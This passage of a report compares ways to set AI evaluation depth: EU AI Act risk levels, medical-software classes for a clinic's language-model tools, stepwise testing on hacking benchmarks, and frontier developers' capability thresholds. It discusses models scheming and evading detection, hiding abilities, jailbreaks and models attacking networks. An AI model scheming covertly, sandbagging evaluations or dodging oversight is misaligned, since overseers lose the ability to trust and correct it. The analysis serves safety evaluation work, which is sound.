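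Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a different method, which they call *severity-first*. The regulator rates the severity of the possible harm, sets a threshold, and estimates probability only for systems above it. They point to the ban on police use of live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places. The ban has exceptions, but it depends on how deeply the practice intrudes on people's rights, not on how often it would cause harm. They similarly read Annex III as a list of uses with severe possible effects. Probability becomes relevant afterwards, when a provider argues that its system poses no significant risk.

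Assessing severity before probability affects which systems end up in the high-risk level. A regulator who started with probability would examine common harms first and might never assess the severity of a rare one. Starting with severity also helps an AI team with little time, because the team can set aside many harmless systems before attempting the difficult estimates of probability.

This is an interpretation of the Act's structure, which the text does not spell out. Severity is also not the only consideration. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace but allows it for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion may be just as great. Gasiola and colleagues account for this by combining the severity-first approach with a second test that weighs the system's purpose and the cost of regulating it. They also note that the Commission has not presented a specific method for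 calculating risk, so a provider that knows its system is high-risk still has to work out how thoroughly to test it.

No one can settle these questions from experience soon, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The Annex III rules were previously due to start on 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review reports, and medical devices are among the products that have until 2028. The Commission must also adopt further legislation specifying which AI systems in regulated products count as high-risk, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

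### A safety case without a severity rating

Developers of the most capable models sometimes publish a safety case, an argument that a model is safe, without rating how much rigour the argument needs. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines one such case, which Google DeepMind published for its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that scheming on that scale would require both great skill at avoiding notice and a working awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that the model did not have both.

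Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work in total. Together they had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluation. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project and was able to comment on a draft near the end.

The safety case does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers first had to decide what it meant. In a separate paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that would "significantly harm humanity" and left the threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues looked at New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, and at a scale that a British government security body uses. They settled on a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

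That definition starts at harm far greater than the top medical class requires. Under IEC 62304, one possible death is enough for class C, so a faulty infusion pump and a nationwide disaster would get the same class. A developer of very capable models who borrowed these classes would probably need to add at least one above C.

The reviewers then rated *criticality*, which is how demanding the evidence should be. They used three factors familiar from car safety engineering:

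- **Severity** was at the highest level. The possible outcomes they identified included attacks on critical infrastructure and help with making biological weapons.
- **Exposure** was substantial. DeepMind wrote of "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant its own staff or all of Google, whose roughly 185,000 employees maintain products with billions of users.
- **Controllability**, the chance of stopping the harm once it has begun, was uncertain. A scheming model would by definition try to avoid detection, and people who oversee AI can become tired, rushed or too trusting.

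Together these pointed to high criticality. Barrett and colleagues say a similar profile in the car and aviation industries would trigger the strictest requirements, such as a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment. DeepMind had published no criticality analysis of its own. The reviewers argue that without one, nobody can say what quality of evidence would be enough. This is a strong argument for rating a system before testing it, since readers of the DeepMind paper can see what tests the company ran but have no standard to compare them with.

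The high rating also changed what evidence the reviewers would accept. They concluded that tests of a model's outward behaviour alone cannot justify a high-criticality deployment, and that reviewers should get more access as the stakes rise. They did not say how many tests or hours the rating required.

The reviewers' assessment depends partly on assumptions. The exposure rating might have been lower if DeepMind had explained who would use the model and for what, although the reviewers considered exposure substantial even within DeepMind alone. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a release. They say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

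Part of the review bears on whether to rate the deployment or the model. DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. That loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is the better example. The damage in both cases was large because the faulty software had direct access to important systems and the usual checks failed, not because anyone hid anything. A fairly ordinary AI model with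 the same access could presumably do similar damage, and testing its stealth would not reveal that risk.

### Independent evaluation for the uses that need it

Independence is a part of evaluation depth that developers have particular reason to ration, because outside evaluators are scarce. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that lawmakers reserve independent verification for higher-risk uses. The criteria would include how severe and how reversible the harm could be, how much the system does without human control, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are, and whether they can contest its decisions. Lawmakers would also consider whether an existing regulator can already assess the system. For other systems, the developer's own tests may be enough.

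The paper bases the decision on how a model is deployed. The same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening would need an outside evaluation. A favourable finding would apply to one version of a system in one setting and not carry over automatically to new users or a new purpose. The paper also cites a survey whose respondents found independent verifiers useful mainly where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse" or where existing oversight was too weak.

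Recent American laws mostly do not base evaluation requirements on the harm a particular use could cause. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risk, whatever their customers do with the models. California has created an official status for verification organisations but does not require anyone to hire one. A hospital that lets a language model adjust medicines would not need an independent evaluation under either law unless it was also a large AI developer.

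### One language model in three uses

No published scheme appears to apply the IEC 62304 classes directly to AI evaluation. The FDA draft builds on ASME V&V 40, the reviewers of the DeepMind safety case looked to cars and aircraft, and the EU AI Act has its own levels. Makers of medical devices that contain AI do assign IEC 62304 classes to their software, but those classes govern development work. The example below only illustrates what a direct transfer could look like, and no regulator has endorsed its classes or amounts of testing.

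Suppose a clinic uses the same language model in three products. The first drafts appointment reminders, the second ranks patients' messages by urgency, and the third changes patients' insulin doses overnight without anyone's approval. (The first might not count as a medical device at all, but the classification rule still works.)

An appointment reminder with the wrong date could make a patient miss dialysis, so the software that sends it can contribute to a hazardous situation. However, the clinic's booking system holds the correct date, and staff phone anyone who does not arrive. If the clinic can show that these calls happen soon enough, the remaining risk may be acceptable, which would make the software class A. But if the messages also told patients when to stop taking blood thinners before surgery, a wrong instruction could kill someone, and without another safeguard the software would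 be class C.

A model ranks patients' messages, and a nurse reads them all in that order by the end of the day. The maker has to assume that the model will sometimes rank a message wrongly, and a message about chest pain at the bottom of the list could wait for hours. The nurse is an external risk control, but she may read that message too late, so the software is class C. The risk might be acceptable if a second nurse skimmed every message within minutes of its arrival and tests showed that she noticed the emergencies. Class B would suit a narrower service, such as one for patients doing physiotherapy exercises, where the worst result of a late reply might be a few days of soreness.

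Too much insulin can kill a sleeping patient before anyone notices. Software that changes treatment by adjusting insulin doses is therefore class C unless something outside it reliably prevents both overdoses and dangerous underdoses. An upper limit on the dose would prevent only the overdoses.

The ranking and treatment products are in the same class, even though most people would probably want more testing for the treatment product. The FDA's two factors would not clearly separate them either, since in both cases the consequence is high and the model alone makes the relevant decision. Controllability does separate them, because the nurse eventually reads a badly ranked message and can often still help, whereas a wrong dose takes effect while the patient and the staff are asleep. The evaluation depths proposed here depend on controllability as well as class.

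| Part of evaluation depth | Appointment reminders (class A) | Ranking messages (class C) | Changing treatment (class C, hard to control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | A few hundred reminders, checked automatically against the booking system | Several thousand past messages, with extra emergencies and unusual wording | Many thousands of simulated nights, including rare combinations of illnesses and medicines |
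| Realism | Sample bookings | Nurses working through a ranked list at normal speed | Simulation, then a period in which the model suggests doses and clinicians decide |
| Expert effort | None beyond the usual testers | Nurses and a doctor judge urgency without seeing the model's ranking | Diabetes specialists set the limits and examine every dangerous suggestion |
| Access | Black-box | Grey-box, with details of training and the developer's own results | White-box |
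| Independence | The developer's own staff | Staff from outside the design team, with an outside check of a sample | Outside evaluators who design and run their own tests |

The team would write these amounts down before the first test and record any later change, as the FDA draft recommends. It could run some tests once for all three products, such as tests of whether the model understands misspelled messages or several languages. Most of the difference in testing time comes from testing each product in its actual setting. If the team had 100 working days, it might spend 5 on the reminders, 35 on the ranking and 60 on the treatment. With an equal split, the reminders would get about 33 days, and testers would spend most of them confirming dates that a short program could check.

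The clinic could also use the class to decide when to test again. Suppose the clinic later wants to let patients reply to their reminders and have the model answer questions such as whether to take insulin on the morning of a scan. The model and most of the code would be the same, but a wrong answer could now put a patient in hospital, so the product would move from class A to class C and need a much deeper evaluation before the clinic switched the replies on.

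## The case for deepening evaluation step by step as results come in

A class assigned in advance can't reflect what testers learn during testing. Suppose the clinic's message-ranking model puts chest pain at the bottom of the list three times in the first 50 messages. The team doesn't need several thousand more messages to know that the product isn't ready. Or suppose a developer worries that a new language model could help someone break into computer systems, but the model can't exploit a flaw even when testers show it the faulty code. The developer would probably learn little more from weeks of realistic attack simulations.

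The alternative is to start with tests that need few resources and move to more demanding ones only when the results justify them. Mougan and colleagues make the fullest case for this in a 2026 article in *Science*. Nine of its 22 authors work at the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the European Commission. They wrote in a personal capacity, and the article does not commit the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

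### Three tests from EU law

The principle of proportionality requires EU regulators to use measures that are suitable, necessary and balanced. Since August 2025, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had to evaluate them for systemic risks, so the regulator must be able to justify how much evaluation it demands. Mougan and colleagues turn each part of the principle into a test for an evaluation.

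An evaluation is *suitable* if it provides enough information about a particular risk. It should be realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous. A quiz on computer security terms would do badly on the first three. It is not realistic, because attackers work with incomplete information and unfamiliar systems. If every recent model scores 95% or more, the quiz is not sensitive, because it cannot detect further improvement. It is also not very specific, because knowing the terms is only loosely related to carrying out an attack. It could still be rigorous if it measured knowledge of the terms accurately and gave similar results when repeated.

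An evaluation is *necessary* if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes the work of designing and running the tests and any intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model or disruption to the provider's service. If 200 automated tasks reveal as much as a two-week exercise by experts, the regulator should ask for the tasks.

*Balancing* means checking that the burden does not clearly outweigh the information. The regulator considers the latest estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, and how certain that estimate is. It also considers the provider's size, its plans for releasing the model, and whether it caused its own difficulties. For example, a company that left only three days for testing before a launch would presumably get little allowance for its tight schedule.

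A rule that ignores cost can leave people unsure when to stop, as happened under EU medical device law. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how the European Commission once insisted that device makers reduce every risk "as far as possible", without regard to economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices then complained that they did not know "where to stop reducing risk", and some consultants advised makers to keep their cost analysis in a separate document. That dispute was about reducing risk, but a testing rule that ignored cost would create the same problem.

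### The trade-off between burden and information

Testers can run most evaluation methods in several versions, with more tasks, more attempts or better tools for the model. Mougan and colleagues picture each method as a curve on a chart of burden against effectiveness, by which they mean how much an evaluation reveals about the risk. Each version of the method is a point on its curve. Versions below a minimum level of effectiveness are unsuitable, however small their burden.

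Suppose evaluation A takes 10 days and scores 60 for effectiveness, B takes 20 days and scores 55, and C takes 40 days and scores 90. B fails the test of necessity because A reveals more in half the time. A and C are both on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of evaluations for which no alternative is at least as informative and less burdensome. Choosing between them requires balancing the extra information from C against its extra burden.

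### Three tests of hacking ability

In the article's worked example, a criminal uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The example compares the three tests introduced earlier, HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym.

HonestCyberEval is the cheap screen. Ristea and Mavroudis (2024), in *HonestCyberEval*, used a version of the Nginx web server that contained 14 planted flaws. For each flaw, they gave the model the faulty files and the type of error to trigger, and patched all the other flaws so that they would not distract it. The model had up to 15 attempts, with feedback after each failure. Testing one model cost between about £1 and $327 in fees. (Mavroudis is also one of the authors of the *Science* article.)

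The next step up is *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which uses 25 real software systems with 40 flaws for which companies had offered rewards of $10 to $30,485. A model has to find a flaw, exploit one that the testers describe, or repair one. The best results in 2025 were 12.5% for finding, 67.5% for exploiting and 90% for repairing, so evaluators can see where in an attack a model gets stuck. The drawback is that adding a system or task can take tens of hours of manual work.

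*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. If a model's true success rate is 20%, a test with 40 independent tasks has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a test with 1,507. Comparing 11 models and several ways of running them cost more than $40,000 in model fees.

Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, then BountyBench or CyberGym if signs of higher risk emerge. They do not say which test any actual model should get, because that depends on all the evidence about the model.

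The order of burden is less clear than the example implies. Fees alone came to $327 for one model on HonestCyberEval and $44 for another on BountyBench's finding tasks. Most of BountyBench's extra burden comes from setup, so a developer that has already installed it could rerun it cheaply. Testers could also reduce CyberGym's burden by running it on a sample of its flaws.

The ranking of tests by realism is also debatable. Mougan and colleagues credit CyberGym with highly realistic tests of the whole process, from discovery to exploitation. But in its main setting, the model receives a description of the flaw, including its type and approximate location. A harder setting provides only the code. Shi, Rheem and colleagues, several of whom had also built CyberGym, wrote in *CyberGym-E2E* (June 2026) that existing tests still failed to capture the full process. Their replacement has 920 flaws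 and covers finding, demonstrating and repairing them.

### Why failing an easy test tells more than passing it

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models could help with a realistic attack. Suppose also that 99% of those 200 would pass an easy screen, as would half of the other 800.

| | Pass the screen | Fail the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models (200) | 198 | 2 |
| Other models (800) | 400 | 400 |

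Before the screen, a given model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. That chance falls to about 0.5% (2 in 402) if the model fails and rises to about 33% (198 in 598) if it passes. A model that fails is therefore almost certainly not dangerous. Passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it makes a harder test more worthwhile. These numbers are illustrative, but the same pattern holds whenever almost every dangerous model would pass and many others would too.

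How much effort this approach saves depends on the kind of harm the testers are looking for. When they worry that a model could help a criminal, they can stop once it fails an easy test, because the failure is reassuring. When they worry that a product will make mistakes, an easy test can quickly show that it is unreliable but can't justify approving it. If the hospital assistant gets the dose wrong in three of 50 simple discharge letters, the developer knows it has to fix the product. If all 50 letters are correct, the developer still knows little about how the assistant handles patients with rare combinations of medicines. For a product such as the overnight insulin system, starting with easy tests would therefore save effort mainly on versions that were never going to work.

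### When the first test misleads

The case for the screen depends on dangerous models passing it, but they may fail if the testers don't get the models' best performance. In the example above, suppose poor testing means that only 60% of the dangerous models pass. Then 80 dangerous models fail along with 400 others, so a model that fails still has a 17% chance of being dangerous. The testers would stop evaluating it at that point, even though the screen has barely lowered the original estimate of 20%.

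Wang and colleagues found that changing a single setting could greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 7.7% of CyberGym's tasks without its "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, and 22.0% with it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 improved only slightly with thinking on. Because the effect varies between models, testers can't correct a low score by applying a standard adjustment.

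Refusals can also lower a score. One of OpenAI's coding agents refused in 14.1% of cases on BountyBench, according to Zhang and colleagues. On HonestCyberEval, the model o1-preview declined some tasks that it later solved. A criminal who got around the refusals would have a more capable tool than the score indicated.

Simple pass marks can also hide near misses. In one HonestCyberEval task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified that an overlong web address would trigger the flaw, but it failed because it never produced one longer than the 2,000 characters needed. A person could have finished the attack by adding more letters. Testers would notice this if they read the attempts, but reading them adds work to the screen.

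Mistakes at the first step matter most because a false reassurance there ends the testing, so no later test can catch it. A false alarm leads to another test, which will probably correct it. Even a quick first screen therefore needs some of the most careful elicitation.

Screening tests also filter out fewer models as models improve. Ristea and Mavroudis found that o1-preview, a model from September 2024, solved 13 of the 14 HonestCyberEval tasks, so almost any leading model would now go straight to the next step. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that by July 2026, AI models were becoming too capable for hacking tests in general.

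A model can also pass the hardest test its evaluators have. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a series of increasingly difficult simulated networks for models to attack. The hardest, Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Such a result shows that a model is at least this capable, but not how much more it could do. The evaluators then have to build a harder test or decide without one.

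### Lighter and fuller evaluations in the EU Code

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models applies part of this approach. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

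*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two levels of evaluation. Measure 1.2 requires providers to run "lighter-touch model evaluations that need not adhere to Appendix 3" throughout a model's life. These evaluations can be automated, and providers choose their trigger points, such as a date, a stage of development or an amount of training compute. Providers also monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. Depending on what they learn, they respond by "increasing the breadth and/or depth of assessment" or by carrying out a full risk assessment.

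A provider must still carry out the full assessment before it puts a new model on the market, even if the light tests give good results. For that assessment, Measure 3.2 calls for "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The provider must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

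Appendix 3 specifies how to run these fuller evaluations. The results must be valid and reproducible, and the testers need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Besides following the earlier elicitation rules, they must try to prevent the model from hiding its abilities. As an example of how much time to allow, the Code states that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". Providers must normally also bring in independent evaluators.

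The Code therefore combines a fixed minimum with step-by-step deepening. The AI Act first selects the most advanced models, and every new one gets a demanding evaluation before release. Results can then increase the depth, but can reduce it only in limited cases. The drafters could ask for this much partly because they expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The same minimum would be excessive if it applied to every small company with a chatbot.

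One exception resembles the lightweight screen. A provider can skip independent evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen, and must know of no other reason to expect more risk. The new model must also score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The reference model must usually have been through the full assessment, though a model released before the Code appeared can also qualify. Comparing two models is easier than judging one in isolation, since the provider only has to show that the new model is no worse.

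The benchmarks for this exception must follow Measure 3.2, which applies the elicitation rules of Appendix 3. The lighter tests during development do not have to follow those rules, even though a misleadingly low score on them could delay closer evaluation. The full assessment before release should reveal the mistake, but the company's own staff may have been using the model for months by then.

These details may change, because the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

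### When to stop

Step-by-step testing does not require anyone to assign a class at the start, which is convenient for a general-purpose model because its uses are mostly unknown before release. When there is no earlier risk estimate, Mougan and colleagues would choose the first test from early signs such as the training data, the development methods and the expected number of users.

Evaluation would continue until evaluators reach "sufficient confidence in their risk estimate". How much confidence is sufficient depends on the possible harm. Suppose two models have failed the screen with identical test results, and each has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. The first would do €1 million of harm if dangerous, so the remaining expected loss is €5,000 and a further test costing €40,000 isn't worth it. The second would do €1 billion of harm, so the expected loss is €5 million and the same test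 could easily be worth its price.

Mougan and colleagues accept this, since they include severity in the balancing test. They also argue that the precautionary principle, which supports acting before the evidence is complete, weighs heavily in favour of continuing to evaluate until confidence is adequate. Their approach differs from the severity-based one mainly in how evaluators use an estimate of how bad the harm could be, which both approaches need. With safety classes, evaluators use it to decide in advance how much evaluation to do, whereas in a stepwise process they use it to judge whether the evidence so far is enough.

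Letting results decide the depth of evaluation also means that developers can again stop when the results suit them. A team can reduce this risk by writing down the steps beforehand. It might decide, for example, that any model solving more than two of the 14 HonestCyberEval tasks will go on to BountyBench, and that an experienced tester will read every failed attempt. The Code requires providers to describe and justify their trigger points in a written framework, but it lets them choose the triggers.

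The hardest part to put into practice is measuring how informative an evaluation is. Real evaluations don't have scores like the 60, 55 and 90 in the example above. One test may reveal more about a system's ability to find flaws and another more about its ability to exploit them, and no common unit exists for comparing the two. Mougan and colleagues place all three cyber tests on the frontier by describing their strengths, without calculating scores. They leave open how much information makes an evaluation suitable, when two evaluations count as equally effective, and how to reduce the burden without losing information. They ask researchers who design evaluations to publish comparisons of burden and effectiveness. Without such comparisons, a regulator can reject a plainly wasteful evaluation but has to rely on judgement when choosing between a less burdensome test and a more informative one.

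## The case for classing general-purpose models by capability

The developer of a general-purpose model cannot work out the deployment harm from an intended use, because customers choose most of the uses, often long after release. If the developer assumed the worst use anyone might find, every model would be in the top class, and the classes would no longer help it decide which models to test most deeply.

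The developer can, however, test what the model can do. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon brings that ability into every product built on it, and gives it to anyone who steals a copy. The developer can therefore investigate the ability once instead of once per product. *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), adds that capability tests are fairly simple to run and avoid the uncertain work of estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, have organised their safety policies around such tests, naming dangerous abilities and setting a capability threshold for each.

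### Anthropic's four thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 deals only with catastrophic risks. Most of the tests in the table below come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model.

| Threshold | What would meet it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage | Experts and non-experts try to plan an attack with the model's help; automated tests of virology skills |
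| New chemical or biological weapons | The model could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | A planning exercise for teams with and without specialists; biological design tasks, one of them compared with the results of 57 people |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the system, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it is moderately able to act alone and hide what it does | Tests of the model's behaviour and its ability to act covertly; the company's monitoring |
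| Automated research | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or automation has probably doubled the pace of AI progress | Comparisons with staff; measurements of the pace of progress |

For the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic also uses *uplift trials*, which compare how well people do with and without the model. It ran some of the tests on an early version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers insights few experts could provide. The biology experts' median rating was 2.

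In the planning exercise, teams had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. The best team without a plant specialist outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic still placed the model below the threshold for new weapons, because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

That decision rests on judgement rather than a fixed score. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next version of the model and agreed that it was below the same threshold, but asked for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered" a different answer. Without such a number, outsiders can see how much testing Anthropic did but not how close the model came to the threshold.

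How deeply Anthropic evaluates a model depends on the model's capability in two ways. If a model does not advance the frontier, the company may skip the most laborious work, such as uplift trials, because the results would probably not change its assessment. Once a model has crossed a threshold and has the matching safeguards, Anthropic may spend less time on whether it crossed. Testers then need to shift their attention to whether the safeguards hold, for example by paying outsiders to find *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

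The threshold for automated research concerns the speed of progress as well as ability. In Anthropic's illustration, ordinary progress multiplies the effective scale of its models by 9 in a year: 3 from more computing power times 3 from better algorithms. Doubling that rate fits two years of progress into one, multiplying the scale by 9 × 9 = 81. The threshold is met only if Anthropic also finds it plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

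On 10 November 2026 the company told investors that it had met this threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be below the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two can both be true, because the announcement was about a trend and the assessment was about a single model. But a medical software class always belongs to a particular device, and when a company meets a threshold by forecast, testers can't tell from that which model to examine.

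### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), for each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without sufficient safeguards.

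The rewrite of 24 February 2026 dropped that general promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following if others don't. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, including in response to less careful competitors.

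The rewrite also changed when Anthropic evaluates risk and who checks the result. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it analyses any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. It has 30 days to do the same for a model it uses internally that poses significantly greater risks. If a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public risk report omits information needed to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full report.

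The policy does not list the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic stopped naming them in advance in October 2024, arguing that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often. This makes sense in a field where tests quickly become outdated as models improve, but it gives up much of the protection of deciding, before seeing any results, how much to test.

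Anthropic's first year under the policy also showed that evaluating models frequently can make the evaluations worse. Anthropic (2026) reports that some early evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company had been evaluating its models every three months, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

The thresholds also changed during 2026. Anthropic redefined the one for automated research in April and again in July, and the one for new weapons in May. Since July, the research threshold does not count as crossed if AI is speeding up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Such changes may improve a threshold, but they make it hard to compare a model's result with its predecessor's.

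### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open up unprecedented new ones. High models need safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). OpenAI was still applying these levels in September 2026, although it had started to rewrite the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

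These levels determine safeguards much more clearly than they determine testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the framework barely covers the evaluations, so readers have to look for them in the documents OpenAI publishes with each model.

OpenAI's previous framework also had Low and Medium levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* says that these levels had little practical effect, since everyone agreed that OpenAI could release a Medium model, but argues that they helped people think about how capable different models were. They might also have helped divide a testing budget, since one model below High can be far closer to it than another and probably deserves more testing.

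Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as the automation of AI research. The company runs early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. An alert leads to a closer assessment, much as in the stepwise approach.

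Developers could define their thresholds more exactly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a template for companies that follow the EU Code, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In the template, a model enters the cyber tier once it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Two teams could apply that rule and compare their results. The rule would still miss a model that failed the long challenges but was very good at one step that criminals find difficult.

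### When tests cannot rule a capability out

Nobody can safely run a full trial of whether a model helps people build a biological weapon, so developers rely on indirect tests, which may be inconclusive.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but it could no longer rule it out. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. METR lists both decisions as precautionary, along with Google DeepMind's similar decision about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Under METR's template, a developer would presume that any model with similar scores on biological tests had reached the tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, showed otherwise.

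Anthropic still makes precautionary assignments. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons because the model is generally more capable than earlier ones it "conservatively treated" that way. For new weapons, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold but applied extra safeguards anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk rather than rely on that judgement alone.

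The precautionary assignments resemble IEC 62304's default to class C. That default applies when a maker has not classified its software, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI raised the tier after testing because the results were inconclusive. A maker that skips the assessment therefore still gets the strictest class, but a precautionary assignment happens only if the developer tests for the dangerous ability and admits what the tests left open.

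The consequences also differ. Class C requires more development and verification work, whereas the higher AI tiers of 2025 mainly brought stronger safeguards. An AI policy could use both rules by treating an untested model as if it belonged in the highest tier until tests ruled the capability out. The drawback is that filters against weapons research also block some legitimate biologists.

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in 2026 shows how an inconclusive result can also lead to deeper evaluation. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still in development. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this preliminary evidence as one reason for stronger safeguards.

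After further tests, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September. The company's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The extra evaluation took less than four weeks and gave the company evidence where it had previously relied on precaution.

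### The Oxford proposals on risk tiers

*Risk Tiers* reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. Its proposal starts from expected harm and treats capability as only one factor in it. Caputo and colleagues propose that developers trace how a capability could lead to injury or loss, including who might misuse the model and how well they could get around safeguards. Governments may have to supply some of that information, since AI companies are poorly placed to gather it on groups such as terrorists.

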